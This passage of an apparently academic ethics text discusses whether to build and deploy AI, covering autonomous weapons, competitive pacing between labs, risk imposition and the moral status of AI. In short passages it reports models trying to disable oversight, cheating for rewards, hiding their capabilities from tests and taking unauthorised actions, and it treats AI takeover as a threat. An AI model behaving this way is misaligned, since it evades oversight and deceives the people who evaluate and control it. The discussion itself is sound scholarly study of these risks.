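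Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that these dangers outweigh the lives that autonomous weapons might save in battle, but they do not quantify either. Suppose the weapons would save 2,000 lives a year for 50 years, or 100,000 in all, and that a nuclear war would kill 50 million people. The weapons would then do more harm than good if they raised the chance of such a war over those 50 years by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small. A critic could just as well guess that autonomous defences would make a first strike harder and lower the chance of war by the same amount.

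The narrow case depends on forecasts too. Tamburrini complained in 2016 that some military experts blurred the difference between what research on autonomous weapons would soon deliver and its distant goals, which gave the public unrealistic expectations. Its predictions about battlefield accuracy are easier to test than predictions about war and deterrence, but the latter involve far more deaths. A consequentialist should not ignore predictions about war and deterrence just because they are vague, but they support limits on particular weapons, such as swarms that could reach nuclear forces, better than they support a ban on everything autonomous.

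### A choice between rules

Wide harms such as an arms race come from many decisions taken together, not from one sentry gun on one border. Reviewers who assess each weapon separately could therefore approve every one and still miss the danger. For this reason, Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the question as a choice between two rules for all states, one permitting autonomous weapons and the other prohibiting them.

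A simple example shows why states might need a common rule. Suppose that two rivals each score 0 when neither has autonomous weapons. If only one fields them, it gains 2 and the other loses 5. If both do, each loses 3. Each government does better for itself by fielding the weapons whatever the other does, since 2 is better than 0 and −3 is better than −5. Both therefore end up at −3, although they could have stayed at 0. An impartial official who also counted the rival's losses would refuse to field the weapons in either case, but few defence ministries are this impartial.

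International lawyers have had a similar disagreement. Markus Wagner argued that whether a state breaks the law by going to war does not depend on the type of weapon it uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for a single attack but reply that the UN Charter also commits states to maintaining peace, and that a general policy of allowing autonomous weapons could make that harder.

A fair comparison of rules has to allow for cheating. In the example, a state that keeps to a ban while its rival breaks it ends up at −5, the worst result for either. Cheating would be easy to hide, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. A narrower ban that inspectors can check may therefore do more good than a broad one that states obey only when it suits them.

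### Decisions that are hard to reverse

A government can lift a ban quickly but may need decades to get rid of an arsenal. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the United States did not finish destroying the last declared stockpile until 2023. When one choice is much harder to reverse than another and more evidence is expected, waiting can be worthwhile even if acting now looks good on average.

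Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its new model is safe. A safe model would do 100 units of good if the developer published its weights today and 90 if it published them in a year. An unsafe one would do 300 units of damage, because nobody could recall the copies. The expected value of publishing today is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

This is better than never publishing. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, waiting and publishing only a safe model would be worth 0.8 × 90 = 72.

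The advantage of waiting disappears if the decision is easy to reverse. If the developer kept the weights on its own servers and could shut down an unsafe model after only 30 units of damage, releasing it today would be worth 74. Waiting also has no advantage if the developer learns nothing during the year, because publishing the same model later, with the same doubts, would be worth only 12. RAND's case for releasing driverless cars early relied partly on this point.

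Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die before a useful system reaches them. The value of waiting therefore supports delays with a stated purpose, such as completing a particular test. Tamburrini's chapter supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons at least until they can distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. That end point addresses the narrow worries much better than the wide ones, because an accurate, reliable weapon might well start a faster arms race.

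### Should anyone build fully autonomous AI?

Two papers from 2025 extend this kind of argument from weapons to AI in general. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI agents on five levels by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model only produces text for a program to print. At the second, it chooses which branch of the program to follow. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

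The researchers, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys and news reports. From these they listed 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and truthfulness, and considered how more autonomy would affect each. They found that some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can save its user more work. But the dangers to privacy, safety and security also grow, because developers can block known routes to harm only while they control what code the agent can run. They saw "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and concluded that people should always keep some control.

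In 1980, computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but a weaker reason to keep them in charge of what meeting-scheduling software does.

Mitchell and colleagues' central claim, that risk rises as people give up control, does not hold for every machine. Waymo's passengers give up all control of the driving, yet its taxis injure people far less often than human drivers do. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that a taxi does one job on streets the company has chosen and does not write its own software. Their claim is more convincing for open-ended agents, where nobody can list in advance what might go wrong. But even for these agents, they show only that more kinds of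 harm become possible, which does not establish that total harm increases.

The definition is also hard to apply. Under their ranking, any agent that writes and runs code for a user seems to count as fully autonomous, including ordinary coding assistants. Elsewhere they reserve the term for systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints". On that reading, a coding assistant confined to a sealed-off computer is acceptable, and the important question is how secure the confinement is.

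*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses the term differently, to mean AI that can develop its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight. It gives 12 arguments against such AI, ranging from human extinction to lost jobs. It cites experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight when researchers pushed them strongly towards a goal. It also cites OECD figures in which reported AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose to more than 600 after ChatGPT appeared. Those figures come from news reports and are not adjusted for the growing number of people using AI, so they are weak evidence of the risk of each use.

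Adewumi and colleagues reply to six objections, including that companies already have safety procedures. They answer that these procedures do not guarantee safety. That is true, but human oversight doesn't guarantee it either, and a consequentialist has to compare the two. Adewumi and colleagues also reject any time limit on their position because they think some of their arguments will always hold. But several of their main arguments are about bias, security flaws and models that cheat to earn rewards in training. Engineers might fix these faults, so those arguments do not support a permanent ban.

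### "If we hold back, others will deploy anyway"

Companies and governments often answer such proposals by saying that their own restraint would achieve nothing. Philosophers sometimes call this the replaceability argument, and it has four premises:

1. If we do not deploy the system, a rival will soon deploy a similar one.
2. The rival's system will do at least as much harm as ours would have done.
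3. Our taking part will do some good that the rival's will not, such as paying for safety research.
4. Deploying a system is wrong only if it leads to a worse outcome than holding back.

If all four are true, it is not wrong for us to deploy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on part of this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he also called building it too fast reckless, so he is defending Anthropic's participation in the race but not building at whatever speed its rivals choose.

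The first premise is often exaggerated. If a rival arrives six months later, that still leaves six months for testing and new laws. Rivals also hold back sometimes. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to reveal a temporary pause in some of its advanced training. But 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Their statement is good evidence that the pressure is real, but they responded to it by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together, not by giving up on restraint.

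Nearly every company can believe the second and third premises about itself. Amodei believes them because of what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's participation also leads other companies to race faster towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. If he is right, a company that deploys because it expects its rivals to deploy is partly causing them to do so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also wary of leaving the judgement to Amodei, whose company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

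Companies have written versions of the argument into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take with dangerous models. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic included a similar clause in its policy of the same period, reasoning that its contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

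These clauses make sense if premises 1 and 2 are true, but when several companies have them, the least careful developer can release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than its rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, since a company can keep lowering its standards and remain slightly safer than a competitor whose standards are also falling. A clause could also commit a company to stricter limits once its rivals accept them.

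### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently made a sacrifice that its competitors had not matched. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to the key paragraph, which StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

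Anthropic's six-week delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. A company can therefore give up a good part of its lead and barely change when someone builds a dangerous system, as the replaceability argument predicts. But the delay is not a clean test of that argument, since Anthropic did not stop its research. The delay may also have other benefits. For example, if it prevents the theft of the model's weights, it will have been worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives no later.

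Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new leading model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Lifland estimated that keeping this up as progress accelerated would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because both estimates depend on one model, their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

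Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the slowdown Amodei offers is far too small. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race. He therefore accepts a form of the replaceability argument, but only after seriously trying to make its first premise false.

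### One's own part in the harm

Deontologists usually dispute the fourth premise. A hired killer cannot excuse a murder by proving that his client would have found someone else. The victim still has a complaint against the person who killed him, even if another killer would have done it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a closer case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, would tell George to accept, and that their answer left out his special responsibility for his own actions. Williams was not a conventional deontologist, but the example fits the agent-centred view that each of us has a duty not to take part in certain projects, even if others will.

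Consequentialists reply that George is putting his own moral purity ahead of the lives of the people whom the other chemist's weapons will kill. This objection is serious if George would slow the work down by taking the job, but much weaker if he would do the same work at the same speed and only feel worse about it.

The deontological reply also applies only where deployment would be wrong. If an army's weapon would kill people who have a right not to be attacked, a rival's plan to build the same weapon does not make using it permissible. When a company's model has a small chance of harming someone, we need to know whether imposing that risk is wrong before we can apply the reply. Threshold deontologists may allow participation in a wrongful project when it would prevent a much greater disaster, so they still need evidence about what rivals will do.

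### Accidents as warnings

Some philosophers take wide consequentialist reasoning much further and ask whether preventing AI accidents could make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her to climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder not to give her any. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

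1. An AI system will eventually suffer a serious safety failure.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that we should not provide the safety measures, although they present this as a puzzle to solve rather than a policy. Critics might reply that safety can improve faster than danger grows, that we can limit the damage from a failure, or that we should look beyond the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that fallible people have to carry out every safety measure, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough.

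An example from Cappelen and colleagues themselves shows the main weakness of the argument. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack bigger, because the town is now attacked first, but it still saves 2,000 lives. A smaller first disaster is better overall only if it makes the later ones less likely or less severe. They accept this for the terrorist, but reply that with AI we cannot be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway, and an early one might prompt better precautions.

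In later work, Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne suggested that people could allow early accidents to happen and then use the alarm to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, share the aim of a ban but doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. A deontologist would add that the plan treats the victims as a means of persuading everyone else. This objection does not apply to campaigning after an accident that people had honestly tried to prevent.

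The plan may not work either. A company can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault that it has since fixed, while a very large one may come too late. An AI system might also behave well until it is powerful enough to do irreparable damage, giving no warning. Sterri and Skjelbred add that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will find it hard to campaign on it convincingly.

They would rather let rapid automation put people out of work and then turn labour movements' anger into support for a ban. They think this is less objectionable because most people accept that firms may replace workers with machines. But they admit that it could also bring authoritarian governments to power and make international cooperation harder, so they are making a similar gamble that a harm will lead to a ban and not to something worse.

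Warnings can have some effect without anyone deliberately allowing harm. Anthropic's earlier pause of several weeks followed two incidents reported in July 2026, and in one of them its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Still, a temporary pause at one company falls far short of the lasting international ban these philosophers have in mind.

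## May developers expose people to risks they have not agreed to?

A company can release a dangerous AI model and, with luck, hurt nobody. It has still exposed people to a chance of harm, and few of them agreed to it. Philosophers call this risk imposition. A consequentialist can weigh the chance of harm along with the release's other expected effects. Deontologists have to explain how exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if they are never hurt.

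### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone aboard. Nearly everyone would say no. A hundred such jumps would save a little over eight hours and kill four people on average.

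Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Both want to do something useful, and both could cause a disaster far greater than the benefit. In Altman's case, the disaster would be an AI that takes control of the world from humans and perhaps kills them all. OpenAI released GPT-5 a day after the date on the paper without causing such a disaster, but this does not show that the decision was right, just as a safe landing would not show that the driver's decision was right.

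Three features of the taxi case do not carry over to AI. The driver's passengers know the risk, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes in AI are far higher on both sides, because a product that may help many millions of people may also endanger 8 billion lives. And the driver asks his passengers first, while Altman asked almost none of the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the case for restraint. The lack of permission clearly does, but the other two are less decisive, because an unknown probability may be far below 1 per cent and a bigger benefit can justify a bigger risk. A further difference favours the developer, since the taxi can safely wait five minutes but delaying a useful model can lead to deaths.

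Häggström puts the burden on developers to show before deployment that the risk is small. He doubts that their tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, and the testers are exposed to the model while they work. He recalls that three physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether the first nuclear test, in 1945, might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable", and the project went ahead with the test anyway. The people in charge did not yet know, as physicists do now, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

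### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose that a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

Häggström takes this figure seriously, but he will not call the release wrong on that basis alone. He is wary of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous outcome, as Pascal did when he argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it worth believing in God. If we always accept the results of such calculations at face value, anyone can talk us into almost anything by telling a story with high enough stakes.

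Counting future generations makes the problem worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, which raises the expected toll from 8,000 to 10 billion. On some of his larger estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ means trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks that crossing a street is more likely than that to cause a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo led to the First World War. The method would therefore forbid crossing the street, which leaves it with little practical use, and he now prefers to leave future generations out of the argument.

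But one in a million is not tiny in this sense, because it is a twentieth of each resident's yearly risk of dying on the road in the invented city, and officials there would take a change of that size seriously. The worry about Pascal also disappears if the risk is large. Häggström puts the current danger from AI well into double-digit percentages, and notes that Amodei put it at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. Both figures are for AI development as a whole, so we can't infer from them how much risk any one release adds.

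Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, raises other objections to expected values in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk. Someone who minimises expected deaths cannot be especially cautious about large disasters, and must prefer a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 50 people to a one-in-1,000 chance of killing one. They must also prefer a 90 per cent chance of killing one individual to a 1 per cent chance of killing each of 100, because the first means 0.9 expected deaths and the second means 1. Many people would find it unfair to put so much of the risk on one individual for so small a gain.

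### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2 per cent, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

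Häggström reads the number more broadly, as the risk of extinction below which Aaronson would see no good enough reason to halt AI development, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. On the original definition, 2 per cent is the risk Aaronson would accept to learn everything we most want to know, so it would not justify taking the same risk for a better coding assistant. On the broader reading, whether the risk is justified depends largely on whether AI reduces the total risk. If AI removed a 5 per cent risk of extinction from pandemics and war and added 2 per cent of its own, everyone would be safer. Either way, the parameter is a personal preference, and a curious person's willingness to risk his own life does not entitle him to risk the lives of people who are less curious.

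Häggström also warns against applying the 2 per cent to each release in turn. If each release has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the chances of surviving 34 and 35 releases are

0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.503 and 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493

so by the 35th release, extinction is more likely than survival. The count includes every company's models, not just OpenAI's. To keep the total at 2 per cent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent, and the companies would have to agree on how to share the allowance.

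The risks are probably not independent. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a common training method secretly produces hostile models, the total may stay close to 2 per cent however many models companies release. Aaronson suggested in a later post, *AI safety: what should actually be done now?*, that people could presumably recognise a slightly dangerous AI before it was too late, which would give developers a chance to stop. But later models are more capable, so the risk per release could rise, and surviving 20 weak models is poor evidence that a strong one is safe. The figure of 35 does show that a limit on risk has to cover the whole series of releases, but for these reasons it is not a forecast.

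### A right that forbids too much

Suppose Adam plays Russian roulette on Ben while Ben is asleep, and the gun does not go off. Ben is neither hurt nor frightened. But Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues that Adam has violated Ben's rights, and that a bystander could have used force to stop him. The obvious explanation is that we have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Yet making toast also exposes the neighbours to a tiny risk of dying in a fire. A right against every risk would forbid making toast, driving and almost everything else, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. But if we have no right against risk, it is hard to explain how Adam wronged Ben.

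Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, found it difficult to imagine a principled place for a cut-off above which risks violate rights, though a cut-off seems the natural solution. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it would be odd if a small enough chance of death did not. A cut-off could also permit acts that seem wrong. If Adam picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers with one bullet among them, points the gun at Ben and pulls the trigger once, Ben's risk is one in 600,000, but Adam still seems to wrong him.

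McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) describes a landowner who can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a one-in-1,000 chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A rule against exposing anyone to a risk above one in 100,000 would forbid using the pond but allow using the river, even though using the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody. An AI product with a billion users can similarly be very safe for each user and still be almost certain to kill someone.

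The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson offered a different solution by denying that rights are absolute. If you suddenly need a drug to survive and its owner is away, you may take it, but you owe the owner compensation. In Thomson's terms, you have infringed the owner's right but not violated it, because a violation is an impermissible infringement. Thomson doubted that there is a right against risk as such, but McCarthy used her ideas to defend one. On his view, every risk infringes a right, and imposing it is permissible if the benefits sufficiently outweigh the burden, which he measures by multiplying the harm by its probability. Making toast therefore needs very little justification, speeding is permissible only in an emergency, and exposing someone to high levels of radiation is almost never permissible.

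This is stricter than a consequentialist sum, since McCarthy thinks the benefit probably has to be much greater than the burden. But critics say that a right protects little if a wish for toast can override it. The theory also has trouble distinguishing a pleasant Sunday drive from an equally pleasant game of Russian roulette when each gives Jones, who lives by the road, a one-in-a-million chance of death. McCarthy suggests that the roulette player intends to impose the risk, while the driver only foresees it. Smith replies with a case in which Adam's toaster is broken and someone offers to make him toast if he plays roulette on Ben. Adam wants only the toast, but he wrongs Ben almost as badly. Holm (2016) reviews both cut-offs and duties of compensation in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can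 give an adequate account of the threshold.

Smith tries to defend the threshold by distinguishing two senses of risk, one based on probability and the other on how much special explanation the harm would need. If Adam's gun kills Ben, the death needs no special explanation, since the bullet had to be in some chamber, whereas a death caused by Adam's toaster would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. On this view, Adam's game violates Ben's rights however many revolvers he uses, because Ben's death would be a normal result of it.

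Under this approach, AI developers would have to explain why a disaster would be abnormal, which they may be unable to do if they don't understand why their model behaves well. The approach is less helpful for driverless taxis, because each fatal crash may have its own special explanation, such as a blocked sensor, even if the fleet predictably kills 15 people a year, and a city needs to know that number. Smith allows that people may have a right against high risk in both senses, which seems the better view.

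### Paying for risks and exchanging them

Nozick saw three ways for a society to treat a risky act. It can ban the act, permit it if the person pays anyone it harms, or permit it if the person pays everyone it puts at risk. Paying those harmed works well when a taxi breaks someone's leg, but nobody can compensate the dead. For risks of death, he thought paying everyone exposed might be the next best option, although calculating and making all the payments would be enormously expensive.

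The developer of a powerful AI model might be unable to afford compensation for the risk it imposes. Suppose a fair price for bearing a one-in-a-million risk of death is $10. A developer that imposed this risk on 8 billion people would owe $80 billion. At a risk of 2 per cent, the same rate gives $200,000 a person, or $1.6 quadrillion in all, more than ten times the world's annual economic output. Compensation after a catastrophe is impossible if nobody survives. Compensation has a larger role for lesser harms, and Endörfer argues that it can be a compromise when an outright ban on a highly beneficial activity would be hard to defend.

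People can also compensate others for the risks they impose by accepting risks in return. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that everyone would agree to a pool in which each person may impose normal risks on others and bears theirs in exchange. Nozick objected that children who die in accidents never get their share of the benefit. Hansson has developed a broader version of the idea. He thinks each of us has a pro tanto right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that others may expose us to one within an "equitable social system of risk-taking" if we benefit from that system ourselves. For example, one neighbour may drive past another's house because the other may do the same. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits.

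This explains much about licensing. Most pedestrians in the invented city accept a new risk from the taxis and get safer streets in return. The wheelchair users face more danger and get nothing in return, so the company should improve its cameras or offer them something valuable. Powerful AI models are a harder case. A farmer in Malawi who never uses one shares the risk of catastrophe with its developers. They may become very rich, and she cannot impose any comparable risk on them. She may eventually benefit from better medicine, but nobody has promised her a share of the gains. Hansson's principle does not settle how large a share would be equitable.

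### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably object to a risk, but they disagree about when to measure the objection. *Ex ante* contractualists measure it before anyone knows the outcome, and discount each person's possible harm by its probability. *Ex post* contractualists consider who will end up hurt and give that person's complaint its full weight.

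Suppose a medical AI would spare each of a million patients a month of severe pain but give each a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error. The *ex ante* view permits the system because every patient has good reason to want it beforehand. The *ex post* view forbids it because someone will probably die, and that person's complaint would be stronger than any complaint another patient would have about enduring a month of pain without the system.

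The *ex post* view gives weight to the victim's complaint, but it brings back the problem of paralysis, because almost every road and power line eventually kills someone. Under the *ex ante* view, whether a system is permissible depends on what people know. If a blood test identified the patient whom the system would kill, she would have an overwhelming complaint and the system would become impermissible. A developer could avoid that complaint by not running the test, unless contractualists add a duty to find out. Smith also points out that the *ex ante* view measures risk only by probability, so it cannot easily distinguish low-risk roulette from making toast.

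Neither view deals well with extinction. Contractualists who compare complaints one at a time find the same complaint, a one-in-a-million risk of death, whether a release endangers one person or 8 billion. A consequentialist finds a millionth of an expected death in the first case and 8,000 in the second. The number of people at risk surely matters here, and Häggström's calculation includes it.

Other contract theorists imagine people choosing rules without knowing who they will be. John Harsanyi assumed they would know the odds and maximise their expected welfare, which would favour the taxis despite the danger to wheelchair users. John Rawls assumed they would not know the odds and would make the worst position as good as possible, which would count against the taxis. Hansson doubts that either approach helps with actual risks, since real people know who they are and face different uncertainties.

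### A veto for each person or a vote for all

Doctors need each patient's informed consent, and any patient can refuse. Applied to AI, the same rule would let any one of 8 billion people veto a release. It would also let any resident stop everyone else in town from driving, and Hansson warns that it would create "a society of stalemates". But he thinks we should not call a procedure informed consent if individuals cannot opt out.

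Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, which would require elections with AI risk as a central issue and voters who are well informed about it. In his view, companies that proceed without this consent seem to do everyone an injustice even if no catastrophe follows, because their products are likely to transform work and the rest of society. He accepts that the thought "someone else will do it" helps explain the companies' conduct, but he does not accept it as an excuse.

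When critics asked who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, Aaronson replied that one could ask the same about the printing press, electric power and cars. This is a fair reply to complaints about ordinary upheaval, although governments did go on to license drivers and regulate power companies. It is a poor reply to objections about extinction risk, because the printing press could not have killed everyone, and people who disliked its effects could respond later with new laws.

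A majority could vote to approve the taxis knowing that they endanger wheelchair users, who would then have the same complaint as before. A vote also covers only those who can take part. A city council represents most of the people its taxis might hit, but American voters cannot consent on behalf of the farmer in Malawi. Häggström wants regulation in the United States followed soon by binding international agreements. These would come closer to global consent, though many governments would sign without asking their citizens.

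### Tolerable risk in war

Civilians in a war zone have not consented to the danger they face. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, nevertheless defend some autonomous weapons, without relying on the total number of lives saved. They use the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system has to be, given its cost, its value and who suffers when it fails. For example, a bridge does not have to withstand a once-in-300-years flood, and if such a flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame. For an autonomous weapon, the tolerance level is how reliably it must attack only combatants. Simpson and Müller argue that this level can be fair to civilians even if it is less than perfect reliability.

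They build on the work of James Lenman, a contractualist who holds that precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected, not just at a lower total. Imagine 20 million people who each have a one-in-500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. Four policies would lower the total:

| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
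| Cut for most, increase for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal cut | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |
| Larger equal cut | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Increasing the risk for a million people is objectionable because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others, even though it saves nine more lives than the equal cut. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons can instead resemble the unequal cut. The army that uses them takes its own soldiers out of danger and also makes enemy civilians safer, though not completely safe. The larger equal cut would be fairer, but the weapons cannot provide it.

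Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using autonomous weapons. A force that includes them must expose an enemy civilian to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. An army may not increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller expect some weapons to meet both conditions, such as those that fight underwater or attack only tanks and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. They want governments to regulate the weapons, not ban them.

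Whether *r*₂ will be lower is uncertain. Arkin expects it to be, but Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, expects the opposite. The baseline is also questionable. Simpson and Müller compare the civilians to villagers below a new dam, who face a new risk that the dam will collapse but a smaller risk of drowning overall. But the villagers' original danger came from nature, while the civilians' comes from the army itself. An invader that kills fewer civilians by switching to robots has done them no favour, because it had no right to endanger them at all. The argument is more persuasive for an army that is entitled to fight.

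The comparison also assumes that the war would happen either way. If autonomous weapons halved the risk to civilians in each war but made wars three times as common, the total risk to civilians would rise by 50 per cent. Simpson and Müller call the worry about more frequent wars serious and present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who supports a ban, argues in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons may be wrong in themselves because using them fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. If so, even a very low risk *r*₂ would not make them permissible. He concedes that if the weapons are only a means by which people kill, the argument depends on conventions about what respect requires. Simpson and Müller expect those conventions to change as robots become familiar.

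### Could developers wrong the systems themselves?

Some philosophers think developers may also owe something to the AI systems they build. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if a system has interests that matter morally, making it safe for people could easily wrong it. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. Her makers place her in simulated situations, trick her into thinking she has escaped, and erase her memories and alter her mind when she makes choices they dislike. They then sell copies of her to do unpaid work.

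Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company may wrong Emma: creating her for such a purpose, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. Deployment exposes her to further harm, because the buyers may include armies and sadists whom the company cannot control.

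Getting Emma's consent would be difficult. The company could train her to agree to her treatment, but the training would begin before she had agreed to anything. She also could not be properly informed while the safety tests depended on deceiving her. Giving her enough pleasure to outweigh the harm would not solve the problem either. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not justify punching her in the nose later. The company chose to create Emma knowing that she could be dangerous, which weakens any plea of self-defence.

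Nobody can be certain that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1 per cent chance that she has interests comparable to a human's would mean her treatment needs justifying. With a million copies, the expected number of beings with such interests would be 10,000. A 1 per cent chance is also larger than the minute probabilities that troubled Häggström. But Bradley and Saad defend 1 per cent as a minimum only for brain emulations, which reproduce the structure of an organ known to support consciousness. For the successors of today's language models, they claim only that the probability is not negligible for those with plausible signs of consciousness. People who think the chance for these models is far below 1 per cent can accept the argument about Emma and still see little objection to deploying them.

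Bradley and Saad want developers to delay systems that merit moral consideration until they have resolved these problems, but do not propose releasing such systems without making them safe. Once a company has built one, the tests that protect people may wrong the system, and skipping the tests would put people at greater risk.

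## Must the system itself understand or follow moral reasons?

A driverless taxi brakes for a child because its software has detected an obstacle, and nothing in the software represents the value of the child's life. To a consequentialist, this matters only if it changes how often taxis hit children. Some deontologists think it matters in its own right when a system has to decide whom to harm, because whoever makes such a decision should understand the moral reasons for and against it. They doubt that a machine can. A weaker condition is that the system should reliably follow sound moral rules, whether or not it understands them.

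### Killing for the right reasons

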